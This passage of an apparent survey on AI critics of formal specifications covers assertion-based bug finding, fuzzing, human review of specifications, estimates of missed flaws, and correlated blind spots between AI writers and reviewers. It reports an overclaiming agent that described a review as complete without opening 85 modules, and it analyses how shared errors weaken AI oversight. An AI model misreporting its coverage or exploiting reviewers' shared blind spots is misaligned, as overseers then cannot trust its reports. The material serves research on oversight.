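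The researchers inserted 564 bugs into four OpenTitan components, and 241 of them passed every test. They then removed duplicates, changes that had no effect, bugs the tests never triggered and cases their tools couldn't handle, which left 68. For each of these, Claude Opus 5.5 read the documentation and a compact record of the component's internal signals, but not its code, and listed behavior that seemed to contradict the documentation. The model then wrote assertions, which are formal conditions the design should always meet, and a proof tool tried to prove or refute each one.

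An assertion confirmed a bug only if it met three conditions:

- The tool found a counterexample to it on the faulty design.
- The tool proved it on the original design.
- The situation it describes can arise in the original design, so the proof isn't vacuous.

The system confirmed 41 of the 68 bugs this way. For 36 of the 41, it also produced a test in which the assertion fails while the scoreboard still reports a pass. When the researchers gave the model only the documentation and signal names, its assertions caught just 11 bugs. Earlier, the model had used the record of what the chip actually did to find the behavior worth writing assertions about.

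Of the 167 assertions, 86 also failed on the original design, and the researchers counted them as wrong. But the model didn't make most of them up. According to the documentation for a pattern generator, disabling a channel resets it, but the original design keeps the channel running until its pattern is complete. All 31 wrong assertions for that component came from this mismatch. When the model examined the four original designs, without any inserted bugs, it reported nine anomalies, all of them real contradictions between the documentation and the design.

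Such assertions counted as errors in the experiment because the original design was assumed to be correct. A proof tool can show that a design conflicts with a sentence in its manual, but not which one the engineers should change. Real projects also have no bug-free original for comparison, so the condition that removed the 86 wrong assertions can be applied only in an experiment. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues propose sending each failing assertion, with its counterexample, to an engineer, who decides what to change.

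### Testing a clean verdict

When a critic reports that it found nothing wrong, there is no counterexample to run. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) makes part of such a verdict testable. An AI agent audits software for security holes, and whenever it judges a piece of code to be safe, it must write the assumption behind that judgment into the code as an assertion. A fuzzer then generates inputs that might break the assertion, and for many numerical assertions it receives a signal of how close each input came to breaking it.

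For example, Little CMS, a color management library, checks that two records describe the same kind of pixel, so an agent may conclude that the records always have the same number of color channels. But a special wildcard value passes the check and lets one record list 13 channels and the other 1. The program crashes only much later, when it unpacks a pixel, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes is unlikely to get that far. If the agent's conclusion is added to the code as an assertion, the fuzzer only has to make the two channel counts differ.

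With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system found 117 vulnerabilities on two benchmarks. It found 45 through broken assertions, 54 by reading the code, and 18 through ordinary crashes during fuzzing. The researchers also ran it on other widely used projects and reported 22 new vulnerabilities, of which developers have fixed or confirmed 16.

A broken assertion can mean that the software has a bug or that the agent's assumption was wrong. Both happened with gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers. The agent assumed that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184, the size of the array that holds them. A malicious packet could set the number to 256, making the program read past the end of the array. The developers fixed this bug over several months. Later, another input gave a number above 184, but this one was legitimate, because one brand of receiver can report up to 230 satellites.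 The developers enlarged the array to 230.

The fuzzer treated these as the same event, a number above 184. Telling them apart required knowledge of satellite receivers. Luo and colleagues leave this decision to a language model, so deciding what counts as a flaw still depends on trust. They also checked by hand whether each of the 22 new vulnerabilities violated the developers' intent.

An assertion that survives fuzzing may still be false, since the fuzzer tries only some inputs. Fuzzing also doesn't test assumptions that the agent never wrote down. In the warehouse, an agent might record that the base stops before anyone is within 1 meter. A fuzzer could test that claim for weeks without moving the arm, because the claim covers only the base.

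### How well people judge specifications

If people have to decide what a specification's authors intended, it matters what they are shown. One option is the formula itself. Researchers who use temporal logic often assume that people can read it, but Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that claimed this and none that had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

In one experiment, 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to say whether every permitted plan wins, whether some permitted plan loses, or whether no plan meets the specification. On average they got 45% right, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Showing the specification as a formula, as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

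Participants tended to approve specifications, so most of their judgments were right when a specification guaranteed a win and wrong when it permitted a loss. They therefore did worst on specifications that were too permissive, which is the flaw a safety review needs to catch. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

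*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tested whether people judge specifications better when they construct examples. In two of the three groups, participants had to draw three permitted paths that win before approving a specification, or one permitted path that loses before rejecting it. In one of these two groups, a program also checked whether each path met the specification.

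| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Drew no paths | 62% |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% |

The differences weren't statistically significant. The scores are higher than in the earlier study, but these participants had only two possible answers, so guessing would yield 50%. The result is discouraging if we hope people can find loopholes by playing with a specification. Counterexamples could still help them, because the participants had to find the losing path themselves. If a critic supplied the path, they would only have to check whether blue lost, which is easy.

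In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that both students and researchers make mistakes even when judging whether a single sequence of states satisfies a temporal logic formula. They began the project after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained the logic incorrectly and the audience didn't notice. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, although participants in the 2022 study had training in logic and a simpler choice to make. A program can do this check without error, so there should be no need to ask a person to do it.

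Programmers have similar trouble with assertions in ordinary code. In an experiment by Kaufman and Murali (2026), described in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by language models. An assertion counted as incorrect if it was too strict, meaning that it rejected some right answer. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

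Programmers did worst on a function that returns the elements two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the incorrect assertion requires two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that assertion recognized the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct one approved it. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behavior. For correct assertions, these ratings rose only slightly with the share of bugs the assertion could catch (a rank correlation of 0.18), so people are not much better at noticing that an assertion is too permissive.

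Plain-English explanations of assertions didn't help programmers. Programmers were less accurate with explanations that left out part of the assertion than with exact ones, and more confident than with no explanation. This suggests being wary of critics that reply in fluent paragraphs, although the experiment tested descriptions of assertions, not objections to them.

Kaufman and Murali also report on ten people who thought aloud while working. Participants judged an assertion wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of them they had worked through a concrete example where it fails. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected the assertion was wrong and used the example to confirm it. People rarely look for such an example unless they already suspect a flaw, so a critic is most useful if it supplies one without being asked.

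Satisfaction with a specification is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In a study in *SpecSyn* (2026), programmers gave machine-written specifications high ratings for clarity and accuracy, similar to their ratings for the reference specifications. The raters in the other experiments were also confident. The TiCoder study provides better evidence for showing people behaviors, since developers judged code far more accurately after answering questions about single inputs. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which turns dangerous traffic situations into formulas, reports that a tool for displaying example behaviors helped the researchers correct their own drafts, even though they have a background in logic.

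### What a counterexample can't express

A counterexample can use only the variables given to the checker, and the original warehouse rule has none for the arm. A critic can still write in prose that this variable is missing and that the arm can hit a worker while the base stands still.

The vacuous certificate from SpecGuard arose from the same kind of gap. The specification had no term for an error, and a constant in the connector masked the omission. A report that the specification can't represent an error would have been more informative than the proof.

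When the translation lacks a concept, the written description often lacks it too. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that the translation would probably have included the concept if the description had.

An engineer can still check part of such an objection, since a minute's search of the specification will confirm that no variable describes the arm. If the engineer then adds the arm's position and speed to the model, the critic can try to produce a proper counterexample. If it can't, the objection was probably mistaken.

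Other objections concern facts about the world. The proof for the warehouse controller assumes that people walk at most 2 meters per second. A critic might object that workers sometimes run at the end of a shift. A checker that accepts the assumed speed will never find a history in which anyone runs, but a supervisor can watch the end of a shift to see whether anyone does. The answer matters because someone running at 5 meters per second covers 2.5 meters during the half second of braking, which is more than the 2.4 meters at which the controller starts to brake.

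Rejecting every report that lacks machine-checked evidence would also discard many correct ones. In the hardware experiment, the model accurately described 55 of the 68 bugs, but for 14 of those 55 it never produced an assertion that met all three conditions, so an engineer who read only confirmed assertions would have missed those 14. With SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 detected 72.8% of the conflicts and certified 49.6%, so a user who accepted only certificates would lose nearly a third of its correct reports.

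The argument against prose objections is that they take almost no effort to write and a lot of time to read. A model's reports of inconsistencies in the rules for AI assistants were also valid far more often when each report had to include a concrete situation. Authors with limited time should therefore start with counterexamples that a checker has confirmed, and reserve a fixed part of the review for prose objections that name a missing concept or a doubtful assumption. They can send back an objection such as "the rule may not cover all hazards", because it gives them nothing to look up, measure or add to the formal model.

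## How can one estimate what an AI reviewer has missed?

When a critic returns neither a counterexample nor a prose objection to the warehouse specification, the specification may have no flaws, or the critic may have missed them. How much this empty report should reassure the engineers depends on the critic's detection rate, the share of existing flaws it finds. Suppose the engineers think it equally likely that the specification has one serious loophole or none. If the critic finds 80% of such loopholes, an empty report lowers the chance of a loophole from 50% to 17%, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17. If the critic finds only 20%, the chance is still 44%.

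The detection rate is zero for anything the critic doesn't read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed a payment system with four planted defects and missed two. The agent truthfully told its user that it had compiled all 221 modules, but it had never opened 85 of them.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that a second model found a serious bug on 29 of the 51 occasions when it reviewed a code change that Claude had already passed. The data come from one programmer's logs, not an experiment, but at that rate a pass from Claude was weak evidence that a change had no serious bugs.

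### Planted flaws

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant flaws and count how many the critic finds. Suppose the warehouse's engineers put 20 flaws into a copy of the specification. The critic finds 16 of them, or 80%, along with 8 flaws that nobody planted. If its detection rate is the same for unplanted flaws, there were 8 / 0.8 = 10 of those, and two are still undiscovered.

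Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 language models descriptions of chip components along with code in Verilog, a hardware language, and asked whether the code was correct. Forty-two designs had two faulty versions each, one with a real bug that a language model had made while writing the code and one with a single deliberate change, such as a swapped operator. Together, the 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the artificial one in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that this is because a swapped operator changes one visible symbol, whereas a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right.

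If the warehouse critic also missed natural flaws three times as often as planted ones, it would find only 40% of them. The estimate would then be 8 / 0.4 = 20 natural flaws, with 12 undiscovered instead of two.

How often a reviewer finds a planted flaw also depends on the material around the flaw. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, researchers deleted one check from reorganized code and asked AI agents to verify the result. When the code had only moved, and the agents could see the old and new versions side by side, they restored the check in all 36 sessions. In a real rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions. An engineer who tests a reviewer by deleting a rule from a neat list would therefore probably overestimate how often it finds flaws in a long specification whose rules depend on one another.

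An average detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of flaw. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), an AI reviewer found 11 of 27 defects planted in medical manuscripts and their supporting files. It caught 5 of 6 errors in the names of reporting frameworks but only 1 of 9 breaches of style conventions and 1 of 5 defects in generated code. Mechanical checks caught all 27, although both the checks and the defects came from the same project.

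A planted flaw should count as found only if the critic identifies that specific flaw. One of Mahmud's weaker reviewers, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled 74% of the buggy modules buggy but explained the defect in only 41%. The planted flaws also need checking. Six of Mahmud's "buggy" modules actually worked correctly, and before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of all apparent misses.

Counting each planted flaw as an independent trial can also mislead, because a critic that misunderstands a document may miss all the flaws in it. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) withdraws a planted-defect result about AI code review that did not hold up after a correction for clustering.

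### Flaws that people have already fixed

Engineers can test the critic on real past flaws instead of artificial ones. They give it an old version of a file, withhold the later correction, and see whether it finds the flaws that people eventually found.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) applies this method to logic bugs, which violate rules that software should follow but that are often only implicit in the code. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers collected 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli.

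The researchers compared four methods:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests its suspicions.
- In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and a step that fails may reveal a bug.
- In assisted fuzzing, it writes checks, and a fuzzer generates inputs that might break them.
- In symbolic execution, an engine treats the input as an unknown and uses a solver to work out which values lead where in the program.

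Each method had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as rediscovered if any input made the old and the corrected program give different results. In the "blind" trials the model received only the code, and in the "informed" trials it also received the rule that the bug broke. With Claude Mythos 5, the methods rediscovered the following numbers of bugs:

| Method | Blind (of 21) | Informed (of 21) |
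|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The two methods that used the least tooling did best. A fuzzer can produce millions of inputs, but it detects a logic bug only if a check flags the wrong output, and writing that check requires knowing the rule that the bug breaks. A model that reads the code can infer a rule and then construct a single input that breaks it. Even the 13 bugs credited to symbolic execution were found by the model reading the source, and the engine confirmed only two of them.

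These rates apply to only one model. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from memory, because the newer models recall some of the old bugs, as *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) notes. Historical flaws may also be easier to find than those that have escaped everyone, because somebody has already found them, and no memory test can remove this bias.

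A gap in a specification is much like a broken unwritten rule. Long before language models, Engler, Chen and colleagues noted in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* that a major obstacle to finding errors is knowing which rules a system must obey, as these are often undocumented. The warehouse's engineers want the arm to move slowly near people, but their specification doesn't require it. A critic that already knows this rule only has to notice that the formula leaves it out, which resembles an informed trial, whereas a critic that doesn't know the rule has to infer it, as in a blind trial.

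In code review, Mythos 5 found about half as many bugs in the blind trials as in the informed ones, and with informal proofs it found fewer than half as many. A specification critic could well do worse, because code contains names, comments and other functions that hint at an unwritten rule, whereas nothing in a formula about distance and speed hints at an arm.

Anthropic also searched for new bugs. According to Antipov, researchers used the proof method to find more than a hundred violations in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides which small programs may run inside the kernel. The verifier works much like a specification, and one violation was a loophole in nearly the sense used for the warehouse rule. Since 2020, the verifier had wrongly applied a pointer rule to 32-bit comparisons, so it accepted programs that could read memory dangerously. The researchers also found a way for any user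 of a Mac to gain full control of it, and several dozen cases in which the Rust compiler accepted programs that break the language's safety promises.

In old versions of the projects it examined, Anthropic found 316 bugs beyond the original 21. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. A score based only on the original 21 would give no credit for finding the 316. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, therefore calls its main measure the "known-defect detection rate" and warns that the code may contain other defects that nobody has labeled.

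The historical test does not measure the false-alarm rate, because the score counted only successes. A model could submit 999 useless inputs and one good one and still get full credit.

### Overlap between two reviewers

A third method needs no known flaws, only two reviewers who don't see each other's reports. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 8 flaws appear in both reports. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, so its detection rate is about two thirds. If its 10 flaws are two thirds of the total, the total is 15. In general, when the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws and share m of them, the estimate is

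N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two reports contain 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different flaws, so about one is still missing. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations, and *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. If the reviewers find no flaws in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

The formula assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first one found it. Correlated reviewers violate this assumption. Suppose a specification has 30 flaws, of which 10 are easy and 20 are hard, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 9 + 2 = 11 flaws. They share 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 easy flaws and 20 × 0.1² = 0.2 hard ones, 8.3 in total. The estimate is 11 × 11 / 8.3 ≈ 14.6, about half the true number. The reports would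 look almost the same as in the first example, but the reviewers would have missed 16 flaws instead of one.

Two runs of one model are the extreme case. If both find the same 12 flaws, the formula gives an estimated total of 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, which would mean the critic has missed nothing. When Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts each on every module, each model gave five identical verdicts on 93% to 94% of the modules, so repeated runs of one model hardly count as separate reviewers.

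When reviewers work in very different ways, another difficulty is measuring their overlap, which strongly affects the estimate. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the language-model system BigSleep found 45 and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. If the 25% is a share of all the distinct bugs found, the tools shared about 16, and the formula gives a total of about 104. But Groß warns that this comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, which was roughly 60% in separate experiments on bugs reported since 2023. At 60%, the same counts would imply about 31 shared bugs and a total of about 54, reducing the estimated number of undiscovered bugs from about 38 to 3.

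The overlap estimate is therefore better evidence that many flaws remain than that few do. If two reviewers who are likely to share blind spots still find mostly different flaws, there are probably many more that neither has found. If they find the same flaws, the specification may have few left, or both reviewers may be missing the same ones.

### The cost of false alarms

A critic can raise its detection rate by reporting more possible flaws, but somebody has to read the reports. Suppose a specification has 500 clauses, 10 of them flawed, and the critic flags 80% of the flawed clauses and 5% of the sound ones.

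| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed clauses | 8 | 2 |
| 490 sound clauses | 24.5 | 465.5 |

The engineers receive about 32 reports, of which 8 are right. Sound clauses outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 24 false reports. A perfect detection rate would add only two true reports, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would remove about 20 false ones.

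The assumed 5% isn't especially pessimistic. SpecGuard's rates ranged from 3.4% to 12%, and Mahmud's reviewers rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules. At the 29% rate Mahmud measured for GPT-5.4, the engineers would have to read about 142 false reports to find the 8 true ones.

In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 to produce 984 bug reports about popular Python packages. They checked 50 by hand and found that 56% were valid and 32% were also worth reporting to the developers. In a later round they paid three experts, who spent an average of an hour on each bug. At an hour per report, checking the 32 reports about the warehouse would take most of a working week, or four hours for each real flaw.

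Ranking the reports helps. When Maaz and colleagues had the model score its own reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. But a reader who checks only those misses the real flaws further down the list, which lowers the effective detection rate. Newer systems also make fewer mistakes. CyberScoop reports that outside security firms and Anthropic reviewed 1,752 AI findings rated high or critical and confirmed over 90% as valid. Even so, Anthropic describes people's capacity to sort, report and fix the bugs as the bottleneck.

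Some reports are careful but not clearly right. The agent in the Python study reported that a function for calculating Easter returned dates that weren't Sundays. The maintainers replied that the function was meant to do this in some years under the Julian calendar. An expert on dates might have spent an hour on that report without learning that the behavior was intentional.

### What a review should report

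A list of confirmed flaws isn't enough to judge a review, because anyone can fill such a list with successes. As Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out about Anthropic's security findings, without the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether the published examples are representative. An invented report on the warehouse specification shows what would help:

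| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Coverage | All 40 rules and the robot model, but not the sensor software |
| Critics | Two models from different developers, with versions and prompts |
| Attempts and compute | Six rounds with each model, at a total cost of $900 |
| Distinct reports before filtering | 61, of which people confirmed 14, rejected 41 and left 6 undecided |
| Planted flaws found | 9 of 12 overall, but 2 of 5 omissions |
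| New confirmed flaws in each round | 7, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 |

The coverage entry should come from logs of what the critics opened, since an agent's own summary can be misleading. The number of attempts matters because a flaw found in only one of twelve runs suggests that other hard-to-find flaws remain. A reader who sees only the final list can't distinguish that flaw from one that every run found. Compute also matters, because a critic that stopped after five minutes may have had more to find.

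Publishing rejected reports lets outsiders check the decisions to reject them. Maaz and colleagues published even the reports they had found invalid. Anthropic (2026) counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone sorted them, on a public dashboard.

The last row shows whether new findings have stopped appearing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a rough estimate of the chance that the next finding will be new. It is the number of flaws found exactly once divided by the total number of findings, including repeats. If the twelve runs found confirmed flaws 70 times and three of those flaws appeared only once, the estimated chance is 3/70, or about 4%.

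That figure applies only to more runs of the same critics on the same material. The critics in the example found only two of the five planted omissions, so the two empty rounds are weak evidence that no rules are missing. The engineers would probably do better to give the critics accident reports from other warehouses before running a seventh round.

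## Do the writer and the critic of a specification share blind spots?

Two critics that miss the same flaws make a specification look cleaner than it is, and so can a critic that misses the same flaws as the writer. Suppose a model formalizes the sentence "The robot must not move near people" and takes "the robot" to mean its base. If a second run of that model reviews the formula, it will probably read the sentence the same way, label a scenario where the base is still but the arm is swinging "accept", and report no flaw. If it writes a second specification for comparison, that one will leave out the arm too.

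### The cost of a correlation

Suppose two critics each miss a share p of the flaws, and r is the correlation between their misses. Let X be 1 when the first critic misses a given flaw and 0 when it finds it, and let Y record the same for the second critic. X and Y each have mean p and variance p(1 − p), so their covariance is r·p(1 − p). The chance that both critics miss the flaw is the mean of XY, which equals the product of the two means plus the covariance:

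p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each critic misses 20% of the flaws, the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation r | Flaws that both critics miss | Share of the first critic's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | none |

A correlation of 0.5 between the two critics' misses triples the number of flaws that survive. If the second critic missed 40% of the flaws, but independently of the first, only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% would survive. A weaker critic with different blind spots can therefore be more useful than a stronger one with similar blind spots.

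Two critics can tend to miss the same flaws even if they have no background in common. In the earlier example of a specification with 10 easy and 20 hard flaws, the two reviewers worked separately, but both usually missed the hard ones. That alone gives their misses a correlation of about 0.61. Replacing one reviewer with someone unconnected to the other wouldn't lower the correlation if the new reviewer found the same flaws hard.

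### Programmers who never met

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and do so independently, two of them fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random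 inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually failed together on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

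About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Each program also had to decide whether three points lie on a line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

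Knight and Leveson thought none of these faults came from an ambiguity in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. They had originally claimed only that independence had failed for one program, and that voting may therefore deliver less reliability than the theory predicts.

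Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Shape of Code counts the shared failures within each language and gets 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. These inputs are all among the 429, so at least 416 inputs made two or more programs fail in each language.

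Ron and colleagues used the original specification and traced many of the shared failures to passages that are hard or ambiguous. This is a concern for specification reviews, because a critic starts from the same informal text as the writer and may misread the same passages. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

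In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the possible benefit such voting achieves. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three prompt styles. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt.

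### Do stronger models share more errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question has three wrong answers, two models that both erred picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

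Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. Different brand names are a poor sign that two models' errors are independent. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

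Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that subtracts agreement due to chance. It builds on an older score called error consistency:

k = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and e is the share one would expect if they were independent. If each model is right 90% of the time, e = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If c is 0.91, then k = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, k equals r in the formula for joint misses. Goel and colleagues refined the score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

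One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

They also had nine models judge the answers of other models without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors were similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate weaker models, and suggest that this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. A critic that would have written the same faulty formula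 as the writer is likely to approve it for the same reason.

Both studies used older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues note that they didn't show that similarity causes the judges' bias. Later evidence is mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

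Newer models' mistakes seem to overlap less when they check work against a list of requirements, which is closer to a critic's job. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and finds an average overlap of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was especially strict, often treating optional conditions as mandatory. This overlap may still exceed chance. If it means the errors both models made as a percentage of the errors either made, two independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

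Stronger models agreed more in their errors in 2025 tests, but it's unclear whether that holds for current models that review specifications. A review can also get worse as models improve, even when their errors aren't correlated. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes an experiment in which the checking model stayed the same while the model it checked improved. The checker missed a growing share of the errors because the remaining ones were subtler. A team that upgrades its specification-writing model but keeps the old critic should therefore remeasure the critic's detection rate.

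### Three false theorems

A project in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well programs can learn from data, shows how stubborn a shared blind spot can be when one model reviews its own work. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, describe about 30,000 lines of Lean that they produced over some 500 hours with the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5. People planned the proofs, and the agent wrote most of them. Three of the statements it was trying to prove were false, and each survived several rounds in which the AI reviewed its own work:

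- One statement bounded the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε), where N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a set. It assumed only that N(ε) is always finite, which isn't enough. For 1,000 points that are all 1.5 apart, with balls centered on the points, N(1) is 1,000 and N(2) is 1.
- Another claimed that at least one of several conditions always holds, but for some parameter values none does.
- The last used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. This works if the curve falls steadily from the rectangle's height, but not if it can rise above it.

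In each case, the agent kept reporting "sorry", Lean's marker for an unfinished proof, and proposed increasingly drastic changes to the structure of the argument. The statements themselves were wrong, but this became clear only when a person constructed counterexamples.

Lean would never have accepted a proof of these statements, so they wasted time but didn't produce false results. A statement that was too permissive would have been more dangerous, because the agent might have proved it easily and had no reason to recheck it. This evidence also comes from a single project with a single model, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many errors self-review caught. Other systems have done better, such as Ax-Prover, which reported some ill-posed competition problems unprompted.

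Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and that somebody look for counterexamples to every nontrivial inequality. They also advise treating a persistent "sorry" as a reason to recheck the statement.

### One intent in two languages

Voting among several drafts can't correct an error that most of them share. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. They had the model Qwen3.6-Flash write 30 formal specifications for a program that takes a list of numbers and returns the largest index at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such index. The most common version, with 8 of the 30, allows the program to return either the correct index or −1 for any list. Only 5 of the 30 were right, so a vote would select the wrong version.

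The wrong version is too permissive. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer should be index 1 (counting from 0), because 0 is smaller than 6. A buggy program that stops its search too early and returns −1 would still satisfy the specification.

Dai and colleagues try to make such errors less likely to coincide by having the model state the intent in two artificial languages that break it up differently. Suppose the intent is "If someone is within 1 meter, the base stands still." Language A might have one construct for "if someone is within 1 meter, then …" and another for "the base stands still", so the rule has two pieces. Language B might also separate "if … then …" from "someone is within 1 meter", so the same rule has three. A model that writes the rule in B can't reuse the structure it had in A.

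The method works as follows:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A solver cuts the drafts into fragments and turns these into the constructs of two languages. Both languages must be able to express every draft, but no draft may have the same tree structure in both.
3. The model formalizes the task ten times in each language.
4. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves that a version in one language is equivalent to a version in the other.

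In the list example, even the wrong drafts contained the pieces of the right specification. In both new languages, the model combined these pieces correctly, and the method accepted the right version.

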